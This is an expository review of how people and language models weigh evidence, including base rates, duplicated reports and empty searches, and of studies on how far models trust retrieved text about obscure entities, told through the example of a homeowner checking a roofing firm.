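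*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in a game where people learned from other people's investment results.

In Enke's experiment, the source chose what to show based on the participant's first guess, which is close to what happens when a suspicious homeowner searches for "scam". Enke's participants knew the rule and could work out the missing numbers, but the homeowner doesn't know how many satisfied customers kept quiet or what the search left out. Reminding her to consider these gaps would therefore not tell her how much to correct her judgment.

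### Whether language models use base rates

Language models did poorly in early tests of probabilistic reasoning. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites other work in which models did better when a problem gave counts, such as "120 of 708 firms", instead of percentages. *BASIL* (2025) reports that the literature at the time showed models struggling with Bayesian reasoning, and cites one study in which they deviated more from Bayes' rule than people did.

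Larger models soon did better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several generations of models ten questions on which people typically form irrational beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs in a simulated courtroom correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but all the models deviated from it, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

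Whether a model reasons before it answers may matter as much as its size. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemma-4-31B had to assign probabilities to four hypotheses. It gave the exact probabilities when reasoning was switched on, but without reasoning it identified only the most likely hypothesis and got the probabilities wrong. The four hypotheses started out equally likely, so the test could not show whether the model neglects uneven base rates.

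*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) set models a more demanding test. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact with a stated prior of 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and two sources that issued three reports each. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt also stated how far reports from the same source shared their errors, so every problem had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers. GPT-6 Luna moved from the prior only about 28 per cent as far as the reports warranted, measured in log-odds, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. Luna ran without reasoning, while Opus and Sol reasoned briefly, so the comparison can't separate model quality from the effect of reasoning.

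The best current models can therefore do the roofing calculation if somebody gives them the numbers. A homeowner's question doesn't include those numbers, so the model has to consider the base rate unprompted, choose a reference class, and guess how often such a query finds complaints about honest firms. None of these experiments tested whether models can do this.

### Whether models discount copies

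Shao and colleagues varied how much one source's three reports depended on each other. Three agreeing reports should count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and as one if they are copies. Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the correct weights at the two intermediate levels. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its thinking disabled, gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

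Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 problems, discarding good evidence and moving their answers away from the exact probability. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A homeowner's model with the same instruction would wrongly count reviews from two different customers as one if they were posted on the same site.

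In those problems, the prompt disclosed who had copied whom. Metales and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary search, using claims about invented people whom no model could already know about. They showed each model 80 false claims, with varying numbers of reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

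| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1 per cent of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports were almost the only evidence they had. Believing a single news report about a stranger's birthplace is reasonable. The double counting is the increase in acceptance when the models saw three copies of a report instead of one. This increase was very large for the two small models and too small to be statistically reliable for the two Geminis.

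Gemini 2.5 Pro went too far by rejecting every claim that carried the note, true or false. If three copies are worth one report, it should have accepted about 64 per cent of the claims, as it did when given one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claims. When the models could also answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that for every claim with the note.

Rewordings are probably the more common problem for the roofer, since sites that gather complaints often paraphrase them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim that came in three wordings. With a note that the three were rewrites of one story, it accepted 36 per cent, but the note made little difference for Flash and phi4. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models heavily discount exact repetitions, and that a stated origin changes how much weight they give a piece of evidence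 even when the origin is unverified. Models might therefore give more weight to a page labelled as an independent investigation, although a false label of independence did not significantly raise acceptance in the experiment by Metales and colleagues.

A model may recognise that two documents share an origin but not allow for it in its judgment. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether models could recognise when separately published medical papers reported on the same clinical trial and, as a separate question, whether they allowed for this when judging a claim. It found that the models gave the related papers too much credit.

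These claims concerned birthplaces, medical findings and abstract yes-or-no facts. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests with complaints against a small firm, and a model might give an accusation less weight than these claims, or more.

### Whether models allow for selective reporting

This question has the least evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with a correct supporting passage, with about half of the passage's sentences removed, or with no passage. Its stated confidence averaged 92.5 per cent with no passage, 94.8 per cent with half and 98.6 per cent with all of it. Its accuracy, in the same order, was 73, 82 and 91.5 per cent. The rise in confidence with half the passage was justified, because the remaining sentences still pointed to the correct answer. But the sentences weren't selected to favour one side, and nothing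 showed the model that any were missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model corrects for a slanted selection.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives a language model Enke's task or a close equivalent. Judging by Opus 5.5's results on dependent reports, a model that good would probably do the calculation correctly if given the selection rule and the range of possible numbers. Enke's reminder, though, worked on people who already had all the information they needed but had not thought to do the calculation. No one has tested whether a model thinks of the roofer's silent customers when nobody has mentioned them.

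## When finding nothing counts as evidence

The homeowner's search found no praise for the roofing firm, no article in the local paper and no notice from a regulator. A suspicious reader may count the missing praise against the firm, while a trusting one may be reassured by the missing notice. The same rule applies to both inferences. A missing record is evidence against a hypothesis to the extent that the search would have found the record if the hypothesis were true.

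The exact version is Bayes' rule applied to an empty search. The likelihood ratio for fraud becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{fraud})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{1 - P(\text{found} \mid \text{fraud})}{1 - P(\text{found} \mid \text{honest})}$$

If a search is equally likely to find a record for an honest firm and a fraudulent one, finding nothing doesn't change the odds that the firm is fraudulent.

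Again with assumed figures, a search for favourable press coverage of a roofing contractor with hundreds of employees finds some with probability 0.95 if the contractor is honest and 0.60 if it is fraudulent. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.40/0.05, or 8, and raises the probability of fraud from a base rate of 2 per cent to 14 per cent. For a firm with a handful of employees, the probabilities of finding coverage might be 0.05 and 0.04. Finding none then multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.95, or about 1.01, and raises the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to 2.02 per cent.

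Finding no good press about the large contractor raises the odds of fraud so much mainly because almost every honest contractor of that size has some. If the probability of having good press were 0.75 for honest contractors and 0.40 for fraudulent ones, the gap would be the same, but finding none would multiply the odds of fraud by only 2.4. Good press is also much weaker evidence than its absence. Finding some would lower the large contractor's probability of fraud only from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, since most fraudulent contractors of that size have some too.

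A person or model used to reading about large companies could easily expect the same press coverage of the roofer and find its absence suspicious, even though hardly any honest roofer gets that much coverage.

### A complete register and a partial search

A missing enforcement notice works in the firm's favour, but how far depends on coverage, meaning how completely the searched material would contain a fact of the relevant kind if the fact existed. Suppose a regulator's register of enforcement actions has an entry for 50 per cent of fraudulent roofers and 1 per cent of honest ones. Let $c$ be the share of entries that the search can reach, and assume that it misses entries about honest and fraudulent firms equally often. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

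$$\frac{1 - 0.50c}{1 - 0.01c}$$

| Share of entries the search reaches | Likelihood ratio if it finds nothing | Probability of fraud if it finds nothing | Probability of fraud if it finds an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 1.1% | 51% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.9% | 51% |

Finding nothing in the complete register halves the 2 per cent base rate, but finding nothing in a web search that surfaces one entry in ten barely changes it. The last column doesn't change, because poor coverage reduces both chances of finding an entry in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 50. A patchy search can therefore turn up bad news that deserves to be taken seriously, even though finding nothing in it is almost no evidence.

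Searching the complete register shows whether a firm has an entry, but half of the fraudulent roofers never get one. Finding no entry therefore only halves the risk that the firm is dishonest.

A "no" can also be probably true even when the search adds little support for it. Of 10,000 roofers, 198 have an entry. Someone who answers "this firm has no entry" after the one-in-ten search finds nothing will be right 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for someone who gives that answer without searching. A model that reports "I searched and found no enforcement action" may leave the homeowner believing that the reassurance comes from the search.

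A firm's absence from a register can also count against it. If the law requires roofers to hold a licence and the licensing office publishes every licence, a missing entry is strong evidence that a roofing firm has none. The main danger is searching under the wrong name, since the office may list the owner's name instead of the firm's trading name.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

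The popular slogan is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. People often credit it to Carl Sagan or Martin Rees, though a version was in print by 1888. As a general principle it conflicts with probability theory. Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $E$ the finding of some record. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The probability of $H$ before the search is thus a weighted average of its two possible values afterwards, so if finding the record would raise the probability, failing to find it must lower it. The drop may be tiny, as with the small roofer's press coverage, and in such cases the slogan is a good rule of thumb. The slogan is also right when a model never searched the register, because $\neg E$ stands for a search that found nothing.

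In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used probability to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", with fossils as his central example. Finding a fossil of an intermediate form supports the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose that intermediate forms certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, that they had a 50% chance of existing if the species don't, and that collectors find only 1% of the forms that existed. The failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.995, which is so close to 1 that it is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

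Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to what he calls the Probabilistic View, on which missing evidence counts only when finding it is highly expected. He points out that scientists who study the deep past argue from missing evidence, although they typically have no high expectation of finding any. He proposes instead that such an argument is warranted when it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. His objection applies to views that require a minimum level of expectation, but the likelihood ratio has no such threshold, and a low expectation simply makes the missing evidence weak. Brewer's proposal is still useful for deciding what to do next. If a search for enforcement actions finds nothing, a sensible next step is to ask whether the regulator deals with firms this small.

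People can also use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to avoid accepting a negative result. US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it against critics who noted the lack of evidence for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) are inclined to think he was not entitled to it. Whether he was depends on how likely the inspections were to find such weapons if they existed, and the slogan distracts from this question.

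### "I would have heard about it by now"

People usually reason from silence by thinking "if that were true I would have heard about it by now", rather than by calculating likelihood ratios. In a 2011 chapter with that title, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that this can be a good way to form a belief. Pedersen and Kallestrup list his five conditions. There must be a source on the subject, its coverage must be reliable, and it must have had enough time to discover and report the fact. The source must also have stayed silent, and the person must be in a position to receive its reports.

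Most of these conditions are doubtful for the roofer. Perhaps nobody monitors small roofers except a licensing office that acts on complaints. If the firm took a deposit last month, no court has had time to rule on it. When a model does the searching, whether a report reaches it also depends on the index, the query and the retriever. The search may miss a notice that exists only as a scanned document on a county website.

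Pedersen and Kallestrup state coverage as the principle that, for a high proportion of claims of a certain kind, a person who relies on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. Suppose this holds for disciplinary action against roofers, and the homeowner has no evidence that the firm was disciplined. Then the firm probably wasn't, and by the same principle she has evidence that it wasn't. So when coverage is good, lacking sufficient evidence for a claim amounts to having sufficient evidence against it, which is the reverse of the slogan.

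Goldberg also describes how the reasoning fails. *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* recounts a conversation in which Goldberg told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard, but the news had given the change relatively little attention. The same inference is reasonable for a sports fan who wonders whether the team has traded its star player, since reporters would announce the trade at once. Thirty years of sound roofs are more like the fall in poverty, because reporters aren't watching for them.

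Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, thinks laypeople can often trust scientists who leave objections unanswered, because a good objection would have changed expert opinion and the public would have heard. But he could not use this reasoning to dismiss a video that dated the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to about 2500 BCE, some nine centuries before the accepted date. The topic is too obscure for him to assume that the media would have reported a change of view. Levy considers this a modest restriction, since the media cover the broad scientific claims behind public policy well. It matters more for the roofer and other little-known people and firms, because it applies to nearly everything anyone might want to know about them.

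Levy adds that coverage depends on facts about the world that the believer may not be able to check. Someone whose sources would have missed a fact can feel just as sure as someone whose sources would have reported it. A language model has the same difficulty, because an empty result can look identical in its input whether the search was excellent or poor.

### Closed worlds, open worlds and CROWN-QA

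Database designers have to decide what a missing entry means. Under a closed-world assumption, the system treats any fact that is not in the database as false, and under an open-world assumption, it treats the fact as unknown. The closed-world assumption works for a railway timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but not for an address book, because a friend with no number listed may still have a telephone. Designers can also declare one part of a database complete and leave the rest open. Web pages rarely carry such declarations, so a model has to infer from ordinary language how much a source covers.

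*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell when finding nothing counts as evidence. One example asks whether any paper at an invented conference, in any track, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If the same list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the right answer is "unknown".

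Let $S(q)$ be the scope of the question and $S(E)$ the scope that the evidence covers. The correct answer is "no" only when the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$. The benchmark contains no questions to which the answer is "yes", so it tests only how a model interprets a missing fact. An earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench (2025), tests whether models can identify material removed from a text, but Min and colleagues point out that it does not test whether a missing fact justifies a "no".

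The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 matched pairs about academic records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two members of a pair share the same question and listed facts, and differ only in the description of coverage. One member has complete coverage. The other has partial coverage in half of the pairs, and complete coverage of the wrong scope in the rest.

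Min and colleagues count two kinds of error. The over-closure rate is how often a model answers "no" when the correct answer is "unknown", and the under-closure rate is how often it answers "unknown" when the correct answer is "no". A model that always gave one of these answers would have a rate of 0 per cent for one error and 100 per cent for the other, so they also report how often a model gets both members of a pair right. Random guessing would achieve this a quarter of the time.

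They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. The table gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate for each prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
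| Rule, with a second look at the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Completeness certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

With the plain prompt, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than to withhold a justified one. They got both members right in 43, 48 and 23 per cent of pairs, and the lowest score, Gemma's, was slightly worse than guessing. In pairs that combined complete evidence with partial evidence, Gemma answered "no" to both members 98 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may come from the prompt, which asked whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and offered two labels without defining them. Stating the rule for choosing between them cut Haiku's unjustified "no" answers by two thirds.

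Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly reduce one error while increasing the other. In their clearest example, Qwen's over-closure fell from 27 to 9 per cent when it reviewed its first answer, but its under-closure rose from 13 to 42 per cent. Their conclusion slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, however. Compared with the plain prompt, the rule with reasoning reduced both errors for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, it reduced over-closure by 51 points and raised under-closure by 4. The share of pairs with both answers right rose to between 68 and 80 per cent.

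### When a source does not announce that it is partial

Reasoning helped much less when the models had to infer coverage from the type of source. In one pair, the complete version introduces the titles with "The master index for the MLConf 2025 proceedings lists these paper titles". The partial version replaces "master index" with "highlights digest". A highlights digest leaves papers out, so a missing title is weak evidence that the paper isn't in the proceedings. Across all the pairs, there were four complete types of source and four partial types. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 16 per cent of the partial versions, Haiku for 22 per cent and Gemma for 7 per cent, averaged over the four types. On the complete versions, the three models averaged between 92 and 99 per cent correct. When the text stated whether the list was complete, the same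 prompt led to correct answers on both versions in at least 95 per cent of pairs.

The labels came from the benchmark's design rather than from human readers, though Min and colleagues inspected a sample by hand. Some labels are open to dispute. A careful person might answer "unknown" even for the master index, because a sentence introducing three titles doesn't establish that the index contains only three. But the models made the overwhelming majority of their errors when the source was an "activity feed", "update bulletin", "briefing summary" or "highlights digest", and "unknown" is much easier to defend in those cases.

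To locate the errors, Min and colleagues had the models fill in a completeness certificate. It has one field for what the question covers, another for what the evidence covers and how completely, and a final true-or-false judgement on whether the evidence covers the whole question. A script then found the first wrong field in each failed certificate. The evidence field was the first wrong one in 50 per cent of Qwen's failures, 45 per cent of Haiku's and 72 per cent of Gemma's. The models usually described the question more accurately than the limits of the source, though their written answers may not reflect the process that produced them.

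Filling in the certificate did not reliably improve the answers. Compared with only stating the rule, it raised the share of pairs with both answers right by 6 points for Qwen and 9 for Haiku, but lowered it by 8 for Gemma. The certificate would still be useful in a search tool, because a person could read the second field and notice that a model had mistaken a few search results for a complete record.

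Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents, using lists of papers from computational linguistics conferences and American drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for the drug atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives the full section, one complete subsection, or the label's summary of highlights, which states that it omits some information. The phrase is missing from all three, but only the full section justifies a "no".

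The same weakness appeared with the conference lists. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered correctly for all of the complete lists, 98 per cent of the lists that were complete for only one of the two collections in question, and 28 per cent of the lists containing only some of the titles. Gemma's figures were 100, 94 and 3 per cent. In twelve of the fifteen combinations of model and prompt, partial lists were clearly harder than lists complete for only one collection, and in none were they easier.

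The models did better on the drug labels, answering "unknown" for 85 to 100 per cent of the highlights summaries with the same prompt. An explicit notice that something is missing evidently helps a good deal. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" for every conference list, even the complete ones, although it had leaned towards "no" on the invented records. A prompt tuned on one kind of document may therefore produce quite different results on another.

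All three models are small. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B have roughly 9 and 12 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is an older model in Anthropic's small, cheap line. A much larger model that reasons at length would probably recognise more often that a highlights digest is incomplete, but we can't tell from these results how much more often. Small models still matter here because developers often use them for low-cost, repetitive steps such as filtering pages or checking claims.

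The homeowner's three pages are incomplete in this way, because search results don't show what the search missed. CROWN-QA's two answers are also too coarse for the homeowner. If a search found no entry for the firm, the answer would be "unknown" whether the search covered 10 or 90 per cent of the register. But finding nothing in 90 per cent of the register lowers the probability of fraud almost as much as finding nothing in all of it.

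### Fact-checkers that never let silence refute a claim

The same problem arises in automated fact-checking whenever a source doesn't mention a claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from samples of them. For each sampled article, a small model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page or other selected sources. It labeled each claim as supported, refuted or, if the evidence didn't settle it, insufficient.

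The prompt told the model that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence". The model could mark a claim as refuted only if the source contained a statement incompatible with it. For example, a claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if the source gives 1850, but the verdict is "insufficient" if the source mentions only that the school is in Paris. A program enforced the rule by searching the model's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changing those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient", which affected 2.3 per cent of the initial refutations.

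Saeed and Razniewski introduced the rule because a naive checker treats a claim that a source doesn't mention as if the source contradicted it, which makes a writer look less truthful than it is. Some earlier checkers could not show the difference because they had only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". Among randomly sampled subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4 per cent of the claims by gpt-5-mini were supported, 1.2 per cent were refuted and 30.5 per cent were insufficient. Two labels would have combined the refuted and insufficient claims, almost a third of the total, and hidden how few were refuted. A human reviewer agreed with 94 per cent of the "insufficient" verdicts checked against Wikipedia but only 82 per cent of the "refuted" ones, so the distinction was difficult even with the rule in place.

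The rule is sound when the source would probably omit the fact even if it were true. Most Wikipedia biographies don't name the subject's first employer, so failing to find a claimed first job there is almost no evidence against it. Similarly, a checker that follows the rule will not declare the claim that the roofer has satisfied customers false just because two complaint pages mention none.

The rule discards information when the source would almost certainly include the fact. For example, someone might check the claim that a chemist won a Nobel Prize against a long Wikipedia biography that mentions no such prize. If 99 in 100 long biographies of Nobel Prize winners mention the prize, its absence divides the odds that the claim is true by about 100. The rule still gives the same verdict as for the first job. Some of the 30.5 per cent are presumably claims of this sort, so 1.2 per cent is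 better read as a rough minimum for the share of false claims than as an estimate.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. The models chose new subjects by following links from articles they had already written, starting from one about the engineer Vannevar Bush. One link away from it, 4 per cent of gpt-5-mini's claims had insufficient evidence, and six links away, 43 per cent did. The share refuted stayed at or below 2 per cent throughout. Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model did not make more false claims about the more distant subjects and that the sources could not confirm what it knew. That may be true, but the figures could look the same if the model invented more about those subjects. Few pages are likely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, because people don't write pages to deny claims that no one has made. The low refutation rate is therefore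 only weak evidence that the model did not make more false claims about obscure subjects.

A better rule would let a checker reject a claim that a source doesn't mention, if the source is complete for that kind of fact. The checker could then reject "this roofer holds a licence" after reading a full register that doesn't list him under any of his names. But the checker would have to judge what each source covers, and the small models tested on CROWN-QA made most of their mistakes on that judgment. With a checker as small as gpt-4.1-nano, a blanket ban on counting omissions as evidence may produce fewer errors than letting it decide case by case, even though the ban discards some good evidence.

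## Why models depend more on retrieved text for unfamiliar names

If a company's name appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, what the model learned about the company can offset a surprising page about it. For the roofing firm, the model has only general knowledge of roofers, customers and complaints sites to weigh against the two complaints, so those pages largely determine what it writes.

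*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked how friendly two people are after reading that one hugged the other. If the two are Harry and Voldemort, the model can also draw on a great deal of training text about their enmity, but if they are Susie and Alia, it has only the sentence about the hug to go on.

A model assigns probabilities to possible answers using both what it learned in training and the retrieved text in its input. For a famous name, training has already made some answers far more probable than others. For an unknown name, the probabilities start out more even, so one sentence in the input can shift most of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work that traced part of the competition between training and input to attention heads, the network components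 that pass information between words. Some heads mostly retrieve facts from training, while others mostly carry over information from the input.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du and colleagues proposed two scores, one for a text and one for an entity. Let $c$ be a text placed before a question $q(e)$ about an entity $e$, and let $a$ be a possible answer. The persuasion score of the text is

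$$\psi(c, q(e)) = \sum_a P_c(a) \log \frac{P_c(a)}{\bar{P}(a)}$$

Here $P_c(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the question after reading $c$, and $\bar{P}(a)$ is the same probability averaged over all the texts it might have read. A score of 0 means that this text made no difference. The susceptibility score of the entity is the average persuasion score over those texts:

$$\chi(q(e)) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q(e)) = H(A \mid q(e)) - H(A \mid C, q(e))$$

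$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so susceptibility is how much knowing the text would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the model's answer.

Suppose a page praising a firm and a page accusing it are equally likely to turn up. For the roofer, the model answers "honest" with probability 0.9 after the praise and 0.1 after the accusation. The average is 0.5, so each page's persuasion score and the overall susceptibility are all about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a national chain that the model knows well, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.85, which gives a susceptibility of about 0.014, roughly a twenty-fifth of the roofer's.

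The score depends on which texts go into the average. If every page a search could return were a similar complaint, each would produce much the same answer as the average, so the roofer's susceptibility would be close to zero even though the pages determined everything the model wrote. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the texts disagreed with one another.

A persuasion score also gives the size of a shift without its direction. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, addressed this with a targeted score, which measures how far a text moves the model towards a chosen answer $a^*$. Its simplest version is the change in that answer's probability when the text is added:

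$$p(a^* \mid c, q) - p(a^* \mid q)$$

If the complaints raise the probability of "dishonest" from 0.1 to 0.4, the targeted score is 0.3, although the model's most probable answer is still "honest". Similarly, in a test with a small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found texts that considerably raised the probability of a false answer without making the model give it.

### Real and invented names

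Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact from a database, such as a country's official language, and collected 50 real and 50 invented names for each. Before each question, they placed a sentence that either stated an answer plainly, stated it emphatically ("Definitely, ...") or denied it. They tested six versions of Pythia, an open model family from 2023.

In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest version showed no significant difference, and the gap generally grew with model size, as expected if the resistance comes from stored knowledge. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Susceptibility varied widely among unfamiliar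 names and was seldom very high among familiar ones.

Emphatic sentences tended to be more persuasive than plain ones for yes-or-no questions, but not for open-ended ones. The homeowner is asking a yes-or-no question, and angry customers usually write emphatically.

The Pythia models were not trained as assistants, and the scores used only the first fragment of each answer. The results are best read as an early demonstration of the effect, because current models behave differently in at least one important way.

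### Tests on newer models

Jeripity Venkata tested five later models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, divided into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In one arrangement, a false sentence came just before the question. One such sentence named David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. In another arrangement, the model first answered from memory and was then told in a second message that a new source contradicted its answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

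| Model | Sentence alone, least viewed | Sentence alone, most viewed | After own answer, least viewed | After own answer, most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

When given only the sentence, every model except Llama followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. For the others, apart from Gemini, familiarity made a clear difference only when the model's own answer was already in the conversation. Most models in this test therefore followed the text by default for famous names as well as obscure ones, but could draw on their knowledge of a famous subject when the set-up brought it out. No set-up can do this for the roofer, because the models have no knowledge of the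 roofer to draw on.

The near-total agreement may partly reflect politeness, since someone who writes that Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it may seem to want an answer that accepts the premise. One independent researcher ran the study using artificial sentences, and film credits are very different from accusations of fraud.

Instructions had a larger effect than familiarity. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer in 6 to 12 per cent of cases, Llama in 51 per cent and DeepSeek in 71 per cent. The second instruction is useful for a well-known film, but a model that followed it strictly would have no basis for an answer about this roofer.

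Prior knowledge also helps a model notice when a claim is absurd. *When to Trust Context* (2025) tested models on text containing false answers that were increasingly far from the truth. Models soon rejected these answers when they had strong prior knowledge of the fact, but when they had little or none, they still agreed with the text more than 70 per cent of the time, however extreme the error. Prior knowledge of a company's record can similarly help a model recognise an accusation that doesn't fit that record, but the model has no such knowledge of the roofer.

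A model can rely on a text and still reason about it poorly. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure and the reasoning the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models tested did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for a small model on inference questions. The models rarely gave the original article's answer, so they weren't simply reciting it.

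The homeowner's model therefore has to rely on the complaints, and it may also be worse at working out from their dates and details whether both are about the same job.

### How researchers measure obscurity

Most of these studies use Wikipedia page views to measure how familiar a name is. Others count the links to and from an entity, or the Wikidata statements about it. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines all of these with the length of the entity's page and the number of outside databases that list it.

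The measures often pick out different entities. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compared 15 of them on a test in which a model is given a text and a picture and must match a name to the right Wikipedia article. The paper took the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of entities on each measure. On average, any two of these groups shared 37 per cent of their members, and some pairs shared as little as 10 per cent. For example, India's withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016 has a rich article but few structured links, while the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, has a thin English article but many structured links.

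Pengpun and colleagues conclude that unpopular entities, which have few page views, are distinct from rare ones, which have few statements. One model scored 81 per cent on the whole test, but about 43 per cent on the entities with the fewest page views and 44 per cent on those with the fewest statements. The two groups were largely different, so a study that used page views alone would have missed many of the entities on which the model did poorly.

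The measures disagree because page views count readers, while statements count what contributors have entered. Page views also depend on the period counted. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) notes that its 12-month window came after the models' training had ended, so a burst of interest could make a name look more familiar than it was to the models.

A model's prior knowledge of a name depends on how often the name occurred in its training text, which most developers don't publish. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts occurrences for the OLMo models, whose makers released all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of their training text. Across 2,000 entities, the rank correlation between page views and occurrences averaged 0.76, but it was only 0.10 among the entities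 with the fewest occurrences and zero for the people in that group.

The high overall figure somewhat overstates how good a guide page views are, because the sample contained only the 200 least and 200 most mentioned entities of each type, and almost any measure can separate those extremes. Correlations also tend to be weaker within a narrow group, but the figure for the most mentioned entities was still 0.41, so page views do seem to be a particularly poor guide for obscure entities like the roofer.

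A count of mentions is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact if the mentions don't contain that fact. A thousand copies of the roofer's telephone number, for example, wouldn't help a model judge his honesty. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked a model's performance better than page views did. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reaches a similar conclusion and uses the term "effective mention frequency" for the number of training documents that state the fact and attach it to the right name.

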